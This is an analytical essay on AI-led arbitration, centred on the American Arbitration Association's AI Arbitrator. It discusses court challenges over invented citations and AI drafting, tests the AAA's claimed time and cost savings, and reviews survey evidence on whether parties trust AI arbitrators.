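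Their second argument concerned the arbitrator's sources. The award cited an article that nobody could find, as well as three court decisions and an arbitration award that didn't exist. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The arbitrator had cited the missing award for a 30-day limit in a contract, but a real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code. The five untraceable sources were the only authorities behind his own reasoning. The others appeared where he summarised the parties' positions. According to a case note on Mondaq, the parties had not argued the invented ones.

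The health authority objected that Quebec law doesn't list the use of AI as a ground for annulment, and that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used it. The judge accepted the first point but held that a serious breach of the agreed procedure is a ground, and that the parties were entitled to a decision from the arbitrator they had chosen. He didn't need an expert, because anyone could look up the citations and he only had to decide whether the arbitrator had probably used AI.

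After finding a significant breach, a Quebec court considers its nature, whether it undermined the integrity of the proceedings, and how far it affected the award. The judge found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result. Because the invented decisions were central to the reasoning, a party could reasonably believe that a closer check would have made the arbitrator reconsider. The judge annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

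The Quebec Superior Court also made clear that not every award with false references or AI drafting should be set aside. An award might survive if the arbitrator used AI only slightly or on a less important issue. Research assistants, clerks and translation tools remain acceptable as long as the arbitrator stays responsible for the text.

The judge called the finding of delegation "inevitable", which overstates the evidence. The arbitrator could have decided for himself that the notice was too late and then asked a chatbot for cases to support that view. This would have been careless, but he would still have decided the outcome. The judge's conclusion makes more sense if writing reasons is part of deciding. The judge quoted a Court of Appeal observation that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to explain it. An arbitrator who lets software write the explanation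 loses that check, even if the first impression was their own.

### LaPaglia v. Valve and a later US case

US courts have had at least one chance to rule on this question, but the case ended without a ruling on it. According to Bloomberg Government, legal observers considered *LaPaglia v. Valve* the first case about whether AI-assisted drafting can amount to outsourcing the arbitrator's role. LaPaglia had lost an American Arbitration Association arbitration against Valve, which runs the Steam video game store. He alleged that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute and had combined his claim with others without consent.

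LaPaglia relied partly on circumstantial evidence. The arbitrator issued the award 15 days after the final brief, following a ten-day hearing with a 2,000-page transcript. He had also mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanting to finish before a trip, according to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. A law clerk for LaPaglia's side then asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written one paragraph, and its answer suggested that an AI had.

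ChatGPT's answer is very weak evidence, because a language model can't reliably identify its own writing. LaPaglia's argument about the award's content was stronger. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces his petition, which lists statements in the award that came from outside the record, including one about horror content on the children's game platform Roblox. If an arbitrator relies on facts from outside the record, the parties can't answer them, whether or not the facts came from ChatGPT. Valve replied that people also write oddly and get facts wrong.

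The petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia decision that doesn't contain it. The words seem to come from a summary of other cases printed in the same volume.

On 9 December 2025, a federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction because the petition raised no question of federal law and the amount in dispute didn't exceed the $75,000 that federal courts require in ordinary disputes between citizens of different states. The same limit would keep a challenge to the $48,000 warehouse award out of federal court in most circumstances. The loser would have to go to a state court, and most state arbitration statutes have similar grounds for setting aside an award. State trial courts publish few decisions, so the law on AI-led awards may develop slowly if most claims are small.

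Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) lists an AI-related increase in challenges to awards among the trends practitioners reported at mid-year. In one of the newer cases, from Massachusetts, former kindergarten teacher Christine Apollos is trying to overturn an arbitration award that upheld her dismissal. Manganis (2026) reported the suit in September in *Fired Teacher Says AI Tainted Review And Arbitration*.

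Apollos had told the arbitrator that her principal used AI to write her evaluation. To support this, she relied on GPTZero, a program that tries to detect AI-generated text. According to her complaint, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Former Concord kindergarten teacher says AI was used in evaluation*, the arbitrator researched GPTZero's reliability after the hearing, partly with other AI programs. She alleges that neither side knew this until he issued his decision, and that some of the studies he cited tested newer technology than she had used. The school district has until 26 January to respond.

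### How consent changes the complaint

The loser of an AI-led case on the AAA's platform can't credibly claim to be surprised that an AI wrote the draft, because the parties agreed to that procedure. The Quebec court, by contrast, annulled the award because the arbitrator departed from the agreed procedure. Consent also weakens an "exceeded powers" challenge, which alleges that the arbitrator went beyond the parties' agreement.

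Consent doesn't excuse the human arbitrator from reviewing the case, though. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, the parties accept the AI's preliminary decision together with a human review, and the AI selects the human arbitrator "to hear and decide the case". An arbitrator who signs without reading has departed from that agreement. The loser could also quote the association's product page, where the association promises that an experienced arbitrator validates every AI output for "logic, fairness, and legal soundness". The page probably isn't part of the contract, but it shows what the parties had reason to expect.

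The winner could answer that the rules don't say how much an arbitrator must read, and that only the AAA may interpret them. If the AAA considered a quick review sufficient, a court might defer to it, but the court would still have to apply section 10. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that parties can't agree to waive section 10's grounds for vacating an award, so the AAA couldn't remove them by changing its rules.

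The losing party can also give up a complaint by staying silent. If the contractor notices at the feedback stage that the AI's summary leaves out a contract clause but says nothing, a court will probably refuse to consider the omission later. In California, SB 574 may give losing parties another argument from January 2027, whatever they agreed to.

### Proving that nobody checked the draft

In the Quebec case, the invented citations proved the fault. The lawyer Jeffrey Hamera calls that case "kind of an anomaly" in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (Simson, 2026) because the arbitrator had not followed current practice in checking citations. Simson asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without such an obvious fault.

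A party that loses on the AAA's platform has to show what the human arbitrator did after the AI wrote the draft. But the party never sees the draft, so it can't tell which parts the arbitrator changed, and it has agreed not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff as witnesses. AI detectors wouldn't help even if they worked, because everyone already knows that an AI wrote the draft.

The platform's records would be better evidence than anyone's memory. They might show which exhibits the arbitrator opened and how much time passed between the draft and the signature. Some such records must exist, because the AAA uses arbitrators' edits to monitor the AI. The rules bar testimony but don't expressly bar a court from ordering the AAA to produce its logs. However, US courts rarely let a losing party investigate how an arbitrator reached a decision without clear evidence of wrongdoing, so the loser could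 need evidence of a careless review before getting the records.

A party can collect some evidence by saving the AI's summaries and the party's own comments on them. Suppose the contractor, citing the timesheet, comments that the summary counts 50 hours of ordinary lighting work as extra work. If the award repeats the mistake in the same words and doesn't mention the comment, the contractor has some evidence that the arbitrator ignored it. The winner could reply that the arbitrator read the comment and disagreed.

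Records of the arbitrator's own work could also help protect an award. The Quebec Superior Court discussed earlier Canadian challenges to immigration decisions that officers had prepared with software called Chinook. Those challenges failed because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision. The comparison is limited because Chinook didn't use AI or make recommendations. Still, it would be hard to accuse an arbitrator of delegating the case if a log showed that they had spent three hours on the exhibits and rewritten a paragraph on waiver.

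### An invented citation

Suppose the award orders the warehouse contractor to pay $48,000 because of a court decision holding that an emailed order waives the need for written approval. The AI invented the decision, and neither party had cited it. The contractor can prove that the decision doesn't exist by searching for it.

Under the Quebec test, the result would depend on how much the award relied on the invented decision. If that decision was the only authority on the decisive issue, a court could well annul the award. If the award also cited three real decisions for the same rule, removing the invented one would change nothing, and the award would probably stand.

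A US court might be harder to persuade, because it could treat the false citation as an ordinary error of law. The contractor should argue that both parties agreed to have a person validate the AI's decision, and that validation must at least include checking the one case the decision relied on. Asking the arbitrator for a correction wouldn't help, because an invented case isn't a clerical error.

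The contractor would have a weaker case if the invented decision came from the subcontractor's opening submission, because the contractor could have checked the citation and objected. It might allege fraud if the subcontractor knew the decision was invented, but fraud would be difficult to prove if the subcontractor had simply trusted a chatbot.

An award with no citations is harder to challenge in this way, but it isn't necessarily better. The rules require only brief reasoning, so the AI could rely on an invented decision in its private analysis and leave it out of the award, and the contractor would have no citation to check.

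### A correct award that the arbitrator didn't read

An arbitrator who signs the draft two minutes after receiving it, without opening an exhibit, has not reviewed anything. This is a more serious breach of the agreement than missing one citation, even if every finding happens to be right.

The loser would struggle to show that the AI drafting made a difference. The Quebec court noted that judges overlook minor irregularities that couldn't have affected the outcome. In the US, misbehaviour must have harmed a party's rights, although section 10 doesn't mention harm when arbitrators exceed their powers. The passage that LaPaglia's petition misattributed would help the loser here, if it describes the older case accurately. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's extract, the arbitrators in that case had other people examine some accounts and adopted their conclusions without looking at the vouchers.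 The court set the award aside.

A court should do the same with the unread award if the facts are clear. Otherwise, human review would be optional whenever the AI was right, and the court would be enforcing a decision that the AI made alone. But a judge may see little point in making two companies repeat a case to get the same answer. Under Section 10, a court "may" vacate an award, which leaves some room to refuse. Judges will seldom face the choice, because when the award is correct, the loser will see no sign that anything went wrong.

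### A point never put to the parties

Suppose the AI finds that the subcontractor gave notice of its extra costs too late. The arbitrator adopts that finding and rejects the $48,000 claim without asking the parties about the notice clause, which neither had mentioned.

The subcontractor can prove this by comparing the award with the submissions, so the ban on testimony doesn't matter. It can argue that the arbitrator broke R-6(c) by going beyond what the parties had argued. It can also show that this hurt its case, because it had records of late notices that the contractor had accepted. A foreign court might find that the subcontractor was unable to present its case. This complaint probably has the best prospects of the three.

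A challenge could still fail in the US. The Supreme Court held in *Oxford Health v. Sutter* (2013) that an arbitrator who even arguably interprets the contract stays within their powers. The notice clause is in the contract, which was in evidence, so the contractor can argue that the arbitrator only read what the parties had filed. If Apollos's account is accurate, she has a clearer complaint, because her arbitrator used research from outside the record. In Quebec, Osman and ARIHQ first argued that they had been denied a chance to be heard, but they withdrew that argument at the hearing, so the court didn't decide whether relying on authorities that neither side had raised would have been enough by itself to set the award aside.

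### What a successful challenge achieves

A party that gets an award set aside can still lose the dispute. Osman persuaded the court to annul the award, but its notice was still about two and a half years late, so a new arbitrator could dismiss the claim for the same reason, citing real authorities.

Challenging the award may cost too much for a small company. If the warehouse contractor owes $43,500 and its lawyer spends 40 hours on the court case at $400 an hour, the contractor pays $16,000 for a chance to start again. In the US, it would usually have to pay that even if it won. Many faulty awards will probably stand because contesting them isn't worth the money.

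The AI-led rules don't cover what happens after a court sets an award aside. If the dispute returns to the platform, the AI will probably receive the same documents and may write nearly the same draft. The parties would then depend on the new human arbitrator to read the file, and might have to pay another $2,500.

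## Is it faster and cheaper, and how good is the evidence?

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises AI-led arbitration as 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. In theory it is faster than the AAA's ordinary procedure, but mainly because it skips two early steps unrelated to drafting an award. The cost claim is weaker because, for a small claim decided without a hearing, the fees are about $2,500 under either procedure.

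### Where the figures come from

In a fact sheet issued on 8 October 2025, the American Arbitration Association promised that the service would cut costs by at least 35% and time by 20–25%. Five days later, it attributed the same figures to "early testing". The service did not open until November, so the figures could not have drawn on any live cases.

In February 2026, the law firm Akin wrote that the AAA was "currently projecting" an award in 30–45 days, instead of 60–75, for a typical low-value case. Eight days later, Bloomberg Government reported only that the AAA said this reduction was possible. The service had one case on its docket in February and had not issued an award by March, so no completed case supported either version.

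By December 2026, the American Arbitration Association was calling the percentages "early results" and applying them to commercial cases as well as construction ones. The AAA has probably carried the figures over from its tests, because the range for time savings is the same as in October 2025 and commercial disputes would be unlikely to produce identical savings. Live cases may now have contributed to the figures, however.

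None of these documents gives the number of cases, the average time and cost of the comparison cases, or a list of what counted as a cost. National Law Review identifies the baseline as traditional documents-only construction arbitrations, which is the right comparison. But if the AAA tested the system on files from finished cases, it could time only the software and the arbitrator's review, not how long a contractor that owes money takes to answer a claim.

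### Two time claims that don't match

A drop from 60–75 days to 30–45 is much larger than 20–25%. At the midpoints, the time falls from 67.5 days to 37.5:

(67.5 − 37.5) / 67.5 ≈ 44%

A cut of 20–25% would instead reduce 60–75 days to 45–60. The two claims overlap only at 45 days, for a case that would otherwise have taken 60. One may describe the trials and the other what the AAA hoped for later. Either way, a subcontractor waiting for $48,000 can't tell whether to expect an award in about five weeks or more than seven.

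### What the deadlines allow

The projection also looks optimistic compared with the deadlines in the American Arbitration Association rules. The response period and the three submission rounds last 10 business days each, so the feedback stage begins after 40 business days, or 56 calendar days. If feedback and the award take five business days each, the case lasts 70 days. A counterclaim adds a round, bringing the total to 84 days (85 in the warehouse case, because of Labor Day). One extension in each of the four rounds would add four weeks.

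A case can finish sooner because each submission deadline after the first runs from the previous filing. For example, the warehouse contractor might bring no counterclaim but use all 20 of its business days. If the subcontractor files its main submission one business day after the response and takes two business days to reply, the award is due 33 business days after filing, or 45 calendar days. A well-prepared claimant can reach the slow end of the AAA's projection this way, even though the contractor uses all its time. It can't reach 30 days, because the contractor's 20 business days take up 28 calendar days.

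The February amendments made early filing slightly less useful. Under the American Arbitration Association's November text, if the parties finished commenting on the summaries before the deadline, the award was due five business days after they finished. Now it is due five business days after the deadline even if they finish early, though the arbitrator can still sign it sooner.

### Where the time saving comes from

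The American Arbitration Association's *AAA Expedited/Fast Track Roadmap*, a guide to its ordinary procedure for small claims, puts the award at day 120–135 in a case with a hearing. Without a hearing, the arbitrator could close the record at about day 95 and would then have 14 days to decide. The table compares the case without a hearing with an AI-led case in which the parties use all the time they are allowed and there is no counterclaim.

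| Stage | Ordinary Fast Track, no hearing (days) | AI-led (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and response | 20 | 14 |
| Parties rank candidates for arbitrator | 15 | – |
| Preliminary hearing | 15 | – |
| Evidence and submissions | 45 | 42 |
| Feedback on AI summaries | – | 7 |
| Award | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 109 | 70 |

The AI-led case is 39 days shorter, and 30 of those days come from skipping the parties' ranking of arbitrator candidates and the preliminary hearing. AI drafting may take a week off the award stage, but the parties then need about a week to check the AI's summaries. The AAA could save most of that time without AI by using a randomly picked human arbitrator and a standard timetable.

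On these figures, the AI-led procedure is 36% faster, or 23% faster if there is a counterclaim, so the advertised 20–25% is believable. However, this compares typical times from the roadmap with deadlines from the AI-led column.

The AAA's figure of 60–75 days for an ordinary case is harder to explain. The AAA may be counting from the preliminary hearing, which the roadmap puts between day 35 and day 50. An award on day 109 would then come 59–74 days later. If so, the AAA's figure of 30–45 days for an AI-led case may also leave out the first weeks, and parties would wait longer than 30–45 days after filing.

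This assumes that the respondent accepts the procedure. A contractor that declines on the last day delays the subcontractor by two weeks, and if the ordinary timetable then starts from the beginning, the award arrives around day 123. With those numbers, trying the AI-led route first shortens the average case only if more than about 26% of respondents accept.

### Fees for the warehouse dispute

The four main costs of an arbitration are the institution's fee, the arbitrator's pay, the lawyers' bills and the parties' own time. The $2,500 per claim charged for AI-led arbitration replaces the first two.

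The ordinary fees in the next table come from the American Arbitration Association's *Construction Industry Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Administrative Fee Schedules* (2017) and from the flat $1,750 that Fast Track construction arbitrators received per case in 2024. The totals cover both sides. The hearing column assumes a one-day, in-person hearing, no room hire, and a final fee due on both the claim and any counterclaim.

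| Dispute | Ordinary, documents only | Ordinary, with hearing | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 claim | $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,500 |
| $48,000 claim and $11,000 counterclaim | $3,250 | $4,850 | $5,000 |
| $100,000 claim | $3,500 | $4,750 | $2,500 |

For the $48,000 claim alone, the AI-led procedure saves nothing on fees compared with an ordinary documents-only case. Once the contractor adds its $11,000 counterclaim, the AI-led case costs 54% more, because the AAA charges a second $2,500 while an ordinary arbitrator's flat fee covers the whole case. The AI-led procedure is cheaper for larger claims. At $100,000, it costs 29% less than an ordinary documents-only case and 47% less than a case with a hearing.

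The 2017 fee schedule may be out of date. The AAA has charged $950 to file commercial claims since 2025. If it now charges the same for a small construction claim, the ordinary procedure would cost $2,700 in total for the $48,000 claim, and the AI-led procedure would save 7%. For a commercial dispute of the same size, the $950 filing fee and the usual 2024 arbitrator's fee of $1,350 come to $2,300, slightly less than the AI-led price.

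In an ordinary case, the parties also help choose the arbitrator from a list of five, though the award need not include reasons.

Parties who settle fare better under the ordinary fees. If the warehouse companies settled on day 25, before the AAA appointed an arbitrator, the subcontractor would get back $250 of its $750 filing fee, bringing the case's fees to $500. On the AI-led platform, it would lose the full $2,500, because the AAA gives no refund once the respondent has agreed. Comparing only cases that end in an award would leave out this difference.

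### Lawyers and the parties' own time

Lawyers usually cost more than the arbitration itself. Suppose each side in the warehouse case pays a lawyer for 20 hours at $400 an hour. With $2,500 in arbitration fees, the dispute costs the two companies $18,500. A 35% saving would be $6,475, but eliminating the arbitration fees entirely would save only $2,500, or about 14%.

If the fee stayed the same, the lawyers would have to work about 16 fewer hours out of 40 to cut the total cost by 35%. The AI-led procedure removes some of their work, such as ranking arbitrators and attending the preliminary hearing. But they still have to collect the timesheets, write the arguments and answer the other side, and they also have to check the AI's summaries. Overall, the procedure probably saves each side an hour or two compared with an ordinary documents-only case. It would save much more time compared with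 a case that has a hearing, but so would any documents-only procedure.

The AAA may have meant only its own fees and the arbitrator's pay. If so, savings of 35–45% imply that the ordinary cases cost between about $3,850 and $4,550. That is plausible for claims of around $100,000 or when the arbitrator charges by the hour, but too high for a $48,000 claim that a Fast Track arbitrator decides on documents.

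A small company would save the most if the platform made it confident enough to do without a lawyer. The subcontractor would save $8,000 this way, but it could lose $48,000 by failing to argue waiver. Its own time is harder to save, because someone at the company still has to find the project manager's email and explain which hours the crew spent on the extra circuits, even if an AI drafts the award.

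### Fast procedures with human decision-makers

In the UK, either party to most construction contracts can refer a dispute to adjudication under the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996. The adjudicator has 28 days from the referral to decide, or up to 42 if the party that referred the dispute agrees. If the subcontractor had given notice on 13 July 2026 and referred the dispute a week later, the decision would have been due on 17 August, seven weeks before the award deadline in the AI-led version of the case. The contractor could not have stopped the adjudication by refusing consent.

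Adjudication can be this quick partly because its mistakes are easier to undo. The decision binds the parties only until a court or arbitrator finally decides the dispute or the parties settle it, so a contractor that was wrongly ordered to pay can try to get its money back, a chance it seldom has after an arbitration award. Adjudication isn't necessarily cheap. Adjudicators often charge by the hour, and even the winner generally pays its own lawyers. Still, human adjudicators can decide building disputes in less time than the AI-led deadlines allow.

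The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also offers arbitration by a human at a predictable price, under its fixed time and cost rules for construction. When it introduced these rules, a claim of $250,000 to $500,000 had to reach an award within 180 days, with at most three hearing days. The AAA charged $5,000, and the arbitrator could charge up to $275 an hour for the hearings and up to 12 hours of study. With three eight-hour hearing days, the parties would pay the AAA and the arbitrator at most about $14,900. The AAA still lists these rules.

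The AI-led price for the same claim would be $2,500, or 83% less, if the AAA accepted it on the platform. Some of the saving would come from dropping the hearing, and some from a person spending less time on a large claim.

### Measured savings from AI elsewhere

Courts and law offices have mostly measured how quickly AI helps people prepare documents, rather than how quickly cases end. The public prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires built a system called Prometea to draft routine legal opinions. Its developers reported that the time needed to prepare 1,000 opinions in housing cases fell from 174 days to 45, but this doesn't show how much sooner families received rulings.

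Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz's *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports a randomised experiment in which law students completed four legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Those who used it finished about 12–32% faster, depending on the task. Current models are much more capable and may save more time. However, the students were drafting documents such as a complaint and a contract, and had no opposing party to wait for.

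Saving an arbitrator many hours can make little difference to the parties. Suppose a human arbitrator spends six hours reading the warehouse file and four writing the award. If the AI saves three of the writing hours, the arbitrator's work falls by 30%, but the award arrives less than a day sooner, and the parties pay the same unless the AAA lowers its price. An arbitrator with a large caseload could clear a backlog faster, which might shorten the wait for everyone, but small claims with a 14-day award deadline are unlikely to build up much of a backlog.

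### A study that would settle the question

The AAA could invite parties with small, documents-only disputes to join a trial and randomly assign each case to one of three procedures: AI-led arbitration, a human arbitrator working alone on the same timetable, or the ordinary Fast Track without a hearing. All three would cost the parties the same during the trial, so price wouldn't affect who took part.

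Random assignment matters because parties who choose AI may have simpler disputes or get on better, so their cases might have ended quickly anyway. The group with a human arbitrator on the AI-led timetable would show how much of the saving comes from the AI. If that group's cases finished as fast as the AI's, the AAA would know that the timetable was responsible.

The AAA would record the dates of every filing and award, and ask each side for its lawyers' bills and the hours its own staff spent on the case. It should also count its own costs, including arbitrators' pay and the software, because a low introductory price can be less than the procedure costs to run. Cases that settled or left the platform would stay in the results of the group they started in. Otherwise, the AI-led group could look fast only because its difficult cases had moved elsewhere.

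Quality would need separate measures, since a fast award can still be wrong. The AAA would log each time the human arbitrator changed the winner or the amount in the AI's draft, and follow every award for at least a year to see whether the loser challenged it and, if so, what the court decided. Experienced arbitrators could also read each file and award without knowing which procedure had produced the award, and record whether they would have reached the same result.

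A study would need relatively few cases to test whether AI makes arbitration faster. If ordinary cases average 109 days with a standard deviation of 30, about 30 cases in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in that time. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in wrong awards from 10% to 15%, it would need about 680 cases in each group. Court challenges are rarer than wrong awards, so even a large trial might not settle whether AI-drafted awards are challenged more often.

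Bates and Torres-Fowler expect that some companies with many similar disputes may run their own pilots and track time, fees, the quality of awards and later challenges. A general contractor with 40 small disputes a year could learn a lot about its own costs this way, but it wouldn't see what its subcontractors spent. The AAA is better placed because it already has the dates of every step on its platform and about 1,400 older documents-only construction cases to compare them with. As an inexpensive first step, it could publish the median time from filing to award for both sets of cases before running any trial.

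## Do parties trust an AI arbitrator enough to choose it?

Few parties seem to have chosen AI-led arbitration in its first months. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) still had only one case in February 2026 and had issued no award by March, and no later count appears to be public as of early December. The AAA's product page lists five industry prizes for the AI Arbitrator, including an Edison Award, but not the number of disputes it has handled.

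Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, described the AAA as "flooded with requests" to use the tool, according to a January 2026 Wall Street Journal article quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Her account is compatible with a nearly empty docket, because a company can ask about the service alone but needs its opponent's agreement to bring a case. For example, if 200 claimants had asked and 2% of respondents had agreed, the AAA would have had four cases.

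McCormack was due to step down on 2 October 2026, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*. Her successors could answer the question by publishing how many respondents the AAA invites and how many accept. Claimants also need the acceptance rate, because trying the AI-led route first probably shortens the average wait only if more than about a quarter of respondents agree.

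Low uptake alone is weak evidence of distrust. Quinn Emanuel attributed the lack of awards partly to the need for both sides to consent, and a party can have good reasons to refuse an AI it trusts.

### Why a respondent might refuse

Once a dispute exists, one side often owes the other money and would rather wait. Suppose the warehouse contractor thinks it has a 70% chance of losing the $48,000 claim. Refusing the AI-led procedure sends the case to the ordinary Fast Track, which takes about 39 days longer. At 8% interest, keeping $48,000 for that long is worth only about $410. But if refusing also creates a 20% chance that the subcontractor runs out of patience or cash and drops the claim, the contractor saves $6,720 on average (0.20 × 0.70 × $48,000).

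The contractor could believe that the AI decides cases very well and still reject it, because a party that knows it is in the wrong does not want an accurate arbitrator.

Some respondents have reasons to accept an AI arbitrator. A contractor benefits from a quick award if it expects to win or needs to close the project's accounts. Two companies that work together every year may care more about ending the dispute than about the $48,000 at stake.

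Even then, each side may suspect whatever the other proposes. If the subcontractor suggests the AI, the contractor may wonder whether the subcontractor's lawyer has already tested the case on similar software and liked the result. That worry is sensible, but people also value a proposal less simply because an opponent made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In an experiment by Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues, 90% of Americans who thought Ronald Reagan had proposed a nuclear arms cut considered it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44% of those who thought Mikhail Gorbachev had proposed it.

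The AAA could avoid some of this suspicion by making the proposal itself. When a small claim arrives under its ordinary rules, the AAA could send both companies the same invitation on the same day, so neither has to wonder why the other suggested it.

### Writing the clause and going first

Companies can also agree to AI-led arbitration in the original contract, before either knows who will owe money. That requires someone to write the clause, but construction lawyers often start from a standard form or the last project's contract. Few clients want to pay them to negotiate how to resolve small disputes that may never happen.

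Few cases would have followed by now even if many companies had added such a clause as soon as the service opened. A clause signed in December 2025 for an 18-month project might not lead to a dispute until 2027. Even then, the case might not be AI-led, because the rules require the respondent to consent again after the claim arrives.

Quinn Emanuel says parties may instead start writing clauses that require a human arbitrator. Those clauses would be a much clearer sign of distrust than a lack of cases. The service is already optional, so a company would gain little from such a clause unless it feared the AAA might change its rules or its own staff might click "Continue" without thinking.

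Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, reported in March that lawyers were excited about the tool but that many were reluctant to be the first to use it. Lawyers have another reason to hesitate, because a client who loses after its lawyer recommended the AI will ask why the lawyer experimented with its money. Lawyers seldom have to defend recommending the ordinary procedure, even when the client loses.

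Every law firm would like to read 50 awards before recommending the service, but there won't be that many until some firms recommend it. To help solve this, the AAA could waive the $2,500 fee for early cases in which both parties let it publish an anonymised award.

People can adopt an AI tool much faster when they don't need an opponent's consent. The AAA has also given arbitrators access to Clearbrief, which checks citations and summarises documents. The American Arbitration Association's *What Legal Leaders Should Know About AI Transformation in Law* reports more than 400 active users within weeks of that launch. An arbitrator can try Clearbrief without anyone else's agreement and ignore its mistakes. The warehouse companies, by contrast, would have to agree to use the AI Arbitrator when they were already in dispute, and the result would normally bind them.

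### What arbitration professionals accept

The largest recent survey of the field, White & Case and Queen Mary University of London's *2025 International Arbitration Survey*, found wide support for AI as an assistant but little for AI that writes an arbitrator's reasons. It drew on 2,402 questionnaires, collected between October and December 2024, and 117 interviews. The survey asked respondents whether it is appropriate for arbitrators to use AI to assist with five tasks, assuming that the arbitrators would oversee the process and review the output. That assumption makes the answers fairly relevant to the AAA's design, which also relies on human review.

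The table sets the answers beside what the parties can check in an AI-led case.

| Task | Respondents who approve | Do the parties see the AI's version before the award? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating damages, costs and interest | 77% | No |
| Summarising submissions or evidence | 66% | Yes |
| Drafting procedural parts of awards and orders | 60% | No |
| Assessing the merits or accuracy of submissions or evidence | 31% | No |
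| Drafting the reasoning | 23% | No |

The parties can check an AI's summaries, which most respondents would already let it write, but not its assessment of the merits or its draft reasons, which most respondents don't want it to produce. Arbitrators (80%) and lawyers who represent parties (85%) opposed AI-drafted reasons at similar rates.

Calculating damages was the most popular use of AI among respondents, probably because it looks like arithmetic. But every damages expert the researchers interviewed had serious reservations about it, since nobody can see what assumptions the software makes. In the warehouse case, the calculation involves deciding which hours count as extra work, not just adding up the timesheets. Most respondents also accepted AI summaries, but one interviewee objected that summarising the facts "is part of the cognitive process of decision-making".

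Respondents were much more comfortable with AI in their own work. 91% expected to use it for factual and legal research within five years, up from 64% who had done so in the previous five. 69% expected to use it at least sometimes to evaluate legal arguments, though only 31% thought arbitrators should use it to assess the merits. Expecting to use AI isn't the same as approving of it, but the gap suggests that many respondents object less to the AI's ability than to its role, since a lawyer can ignore a bad AI assessment but a party can't ignore an award.

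The documents-only format doesn't seem to deter parties from AI-led arbitration. A survey by White & Case and Queen Mary University of London found that respondents who had used expedited procedures and paper-only arbitration were very satisfied with them, and most would use them again. Asked to choose up to three things that deter people from using more AI, 51% of respondents chose undetected errors and bias, 47% chose confidentiality or data breaches, and 28% chose the risk that a losing party would challenge the award.

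In her slides for the American Arbitration Association (AAA), Diana Didia wrote that parties should be able to "enable, limit, or decline AI features". The AI-led rules bundle those features together, so a party that wants the summaries must also accept the AI's preliminary decision. The AAA could give the warehouse companies an option it doesn't offer now, with AI summaries and a timeline but a human arbitrator who analyses the issues and writes the award alone. This would take more of the arbitrator's time, but it would match what most respondents accept, and more parties might agree to it.

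### Whose opinions the surveys measure

The Queen Mary survey can't show what an American electrical subcontractor thinks of AI arbitrators. Clients decide whether to opt in, but in-house lawyers for companies and governments made up only 10% of respondents. Private practitioners, arbitrators, and people who do both jobs made up 66%, and some of them would lose work to a cheap AI service. North America accounted for only 10% of the regions that respondents named as their main place of work. The survey also concerned international arbitration, which usually involves far more money than an unpaid wiring bill.

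A commentary on the Conflict of Laws website, *The 2025 International Arbitration Survey*, notes that the survey's sample was not random and its response rate is unknown. People with strong views on arbitration were probably more likely to answer. According to *Discover key insights from the 2025 International Arbitration Survey*, published by White & Case, the law firm, which has a large arbitration practice, supported the research and donated to a children's rights charity for every completed questionnaire. The donation did not depend on respondents' views of AI, so it is unlikely to have biased the results in either direction.

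The answers are also two years old. Respondents gave them almost a year before the AAA opened its service, when AI models were much weaker. Opinions may have become more favorable since then, or less favorable after the Quebec annulment.

Stated enthusiasm is also a poor guide to use. In Queen Mary's 2018 survey, 78% of respondents agreed that international arbitration should use AI more often, but 68% said they never or rarely used it. Arbitrators have been slower than other lawyers to adopt AI. A survey described in Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* found that 13% of arbitrators used AI tools, compared with 31% of lawyers in a 2025 American Bar Association survey of more than 2,800 people. A quarter of respondents to the arbitrator survey were at least conditionally open to such tools.

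### Does using AI make people trust it?

In September 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) published a survey study with Jus Mundi, a legal research company that sells AI tools. Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who don't, according to the AAA's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026).

The title claims more than that comparison can support. Suppose 50 of 100 arbitrators trust AI, and 40 of them start using it, along with 10 of the other 50. In a survey, 80% of users would then say they trust AI, compared with only 20% of non-users, even though using it changed nobody's mind. To show that trust grows with experience, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or give the tool to a random half of them.

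Experience may well increase trust, as it does with many technologies. But both organisations sell AI products and benefit if lawyers believe that reluctance fades with practice, so independent confirmation would help. Lawyers who have learned to trust AI to find cases also haven't yet seen it decide one. They can check a citation in a minute, but the warehouse contractor may never find out whether the AI was right about waiver.

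### How fair people find AI judges

Experiments with the general public have mostly concerned courts. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people considered a proceeding before an AI judge less fair than the same proceeding before a human one. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and when people could understand its decision. With those additions, people sometimes thought the AI proceeding was as fair as a human one that lacked them. Human judges seemed fairer mainly because people believed they were more accurate and thorough. An institution with good accuracy figures could try to change that belief.

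*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2023) reports two experiments with 1,822 people. Participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster than a human judge, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court when a human would decide. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases. This is mildly encouraging for the AAA, since few parties are likely to find a dispute over extra circuits in a warehouse emotional, although the owner of a firm that might fail without the $48,000 could.

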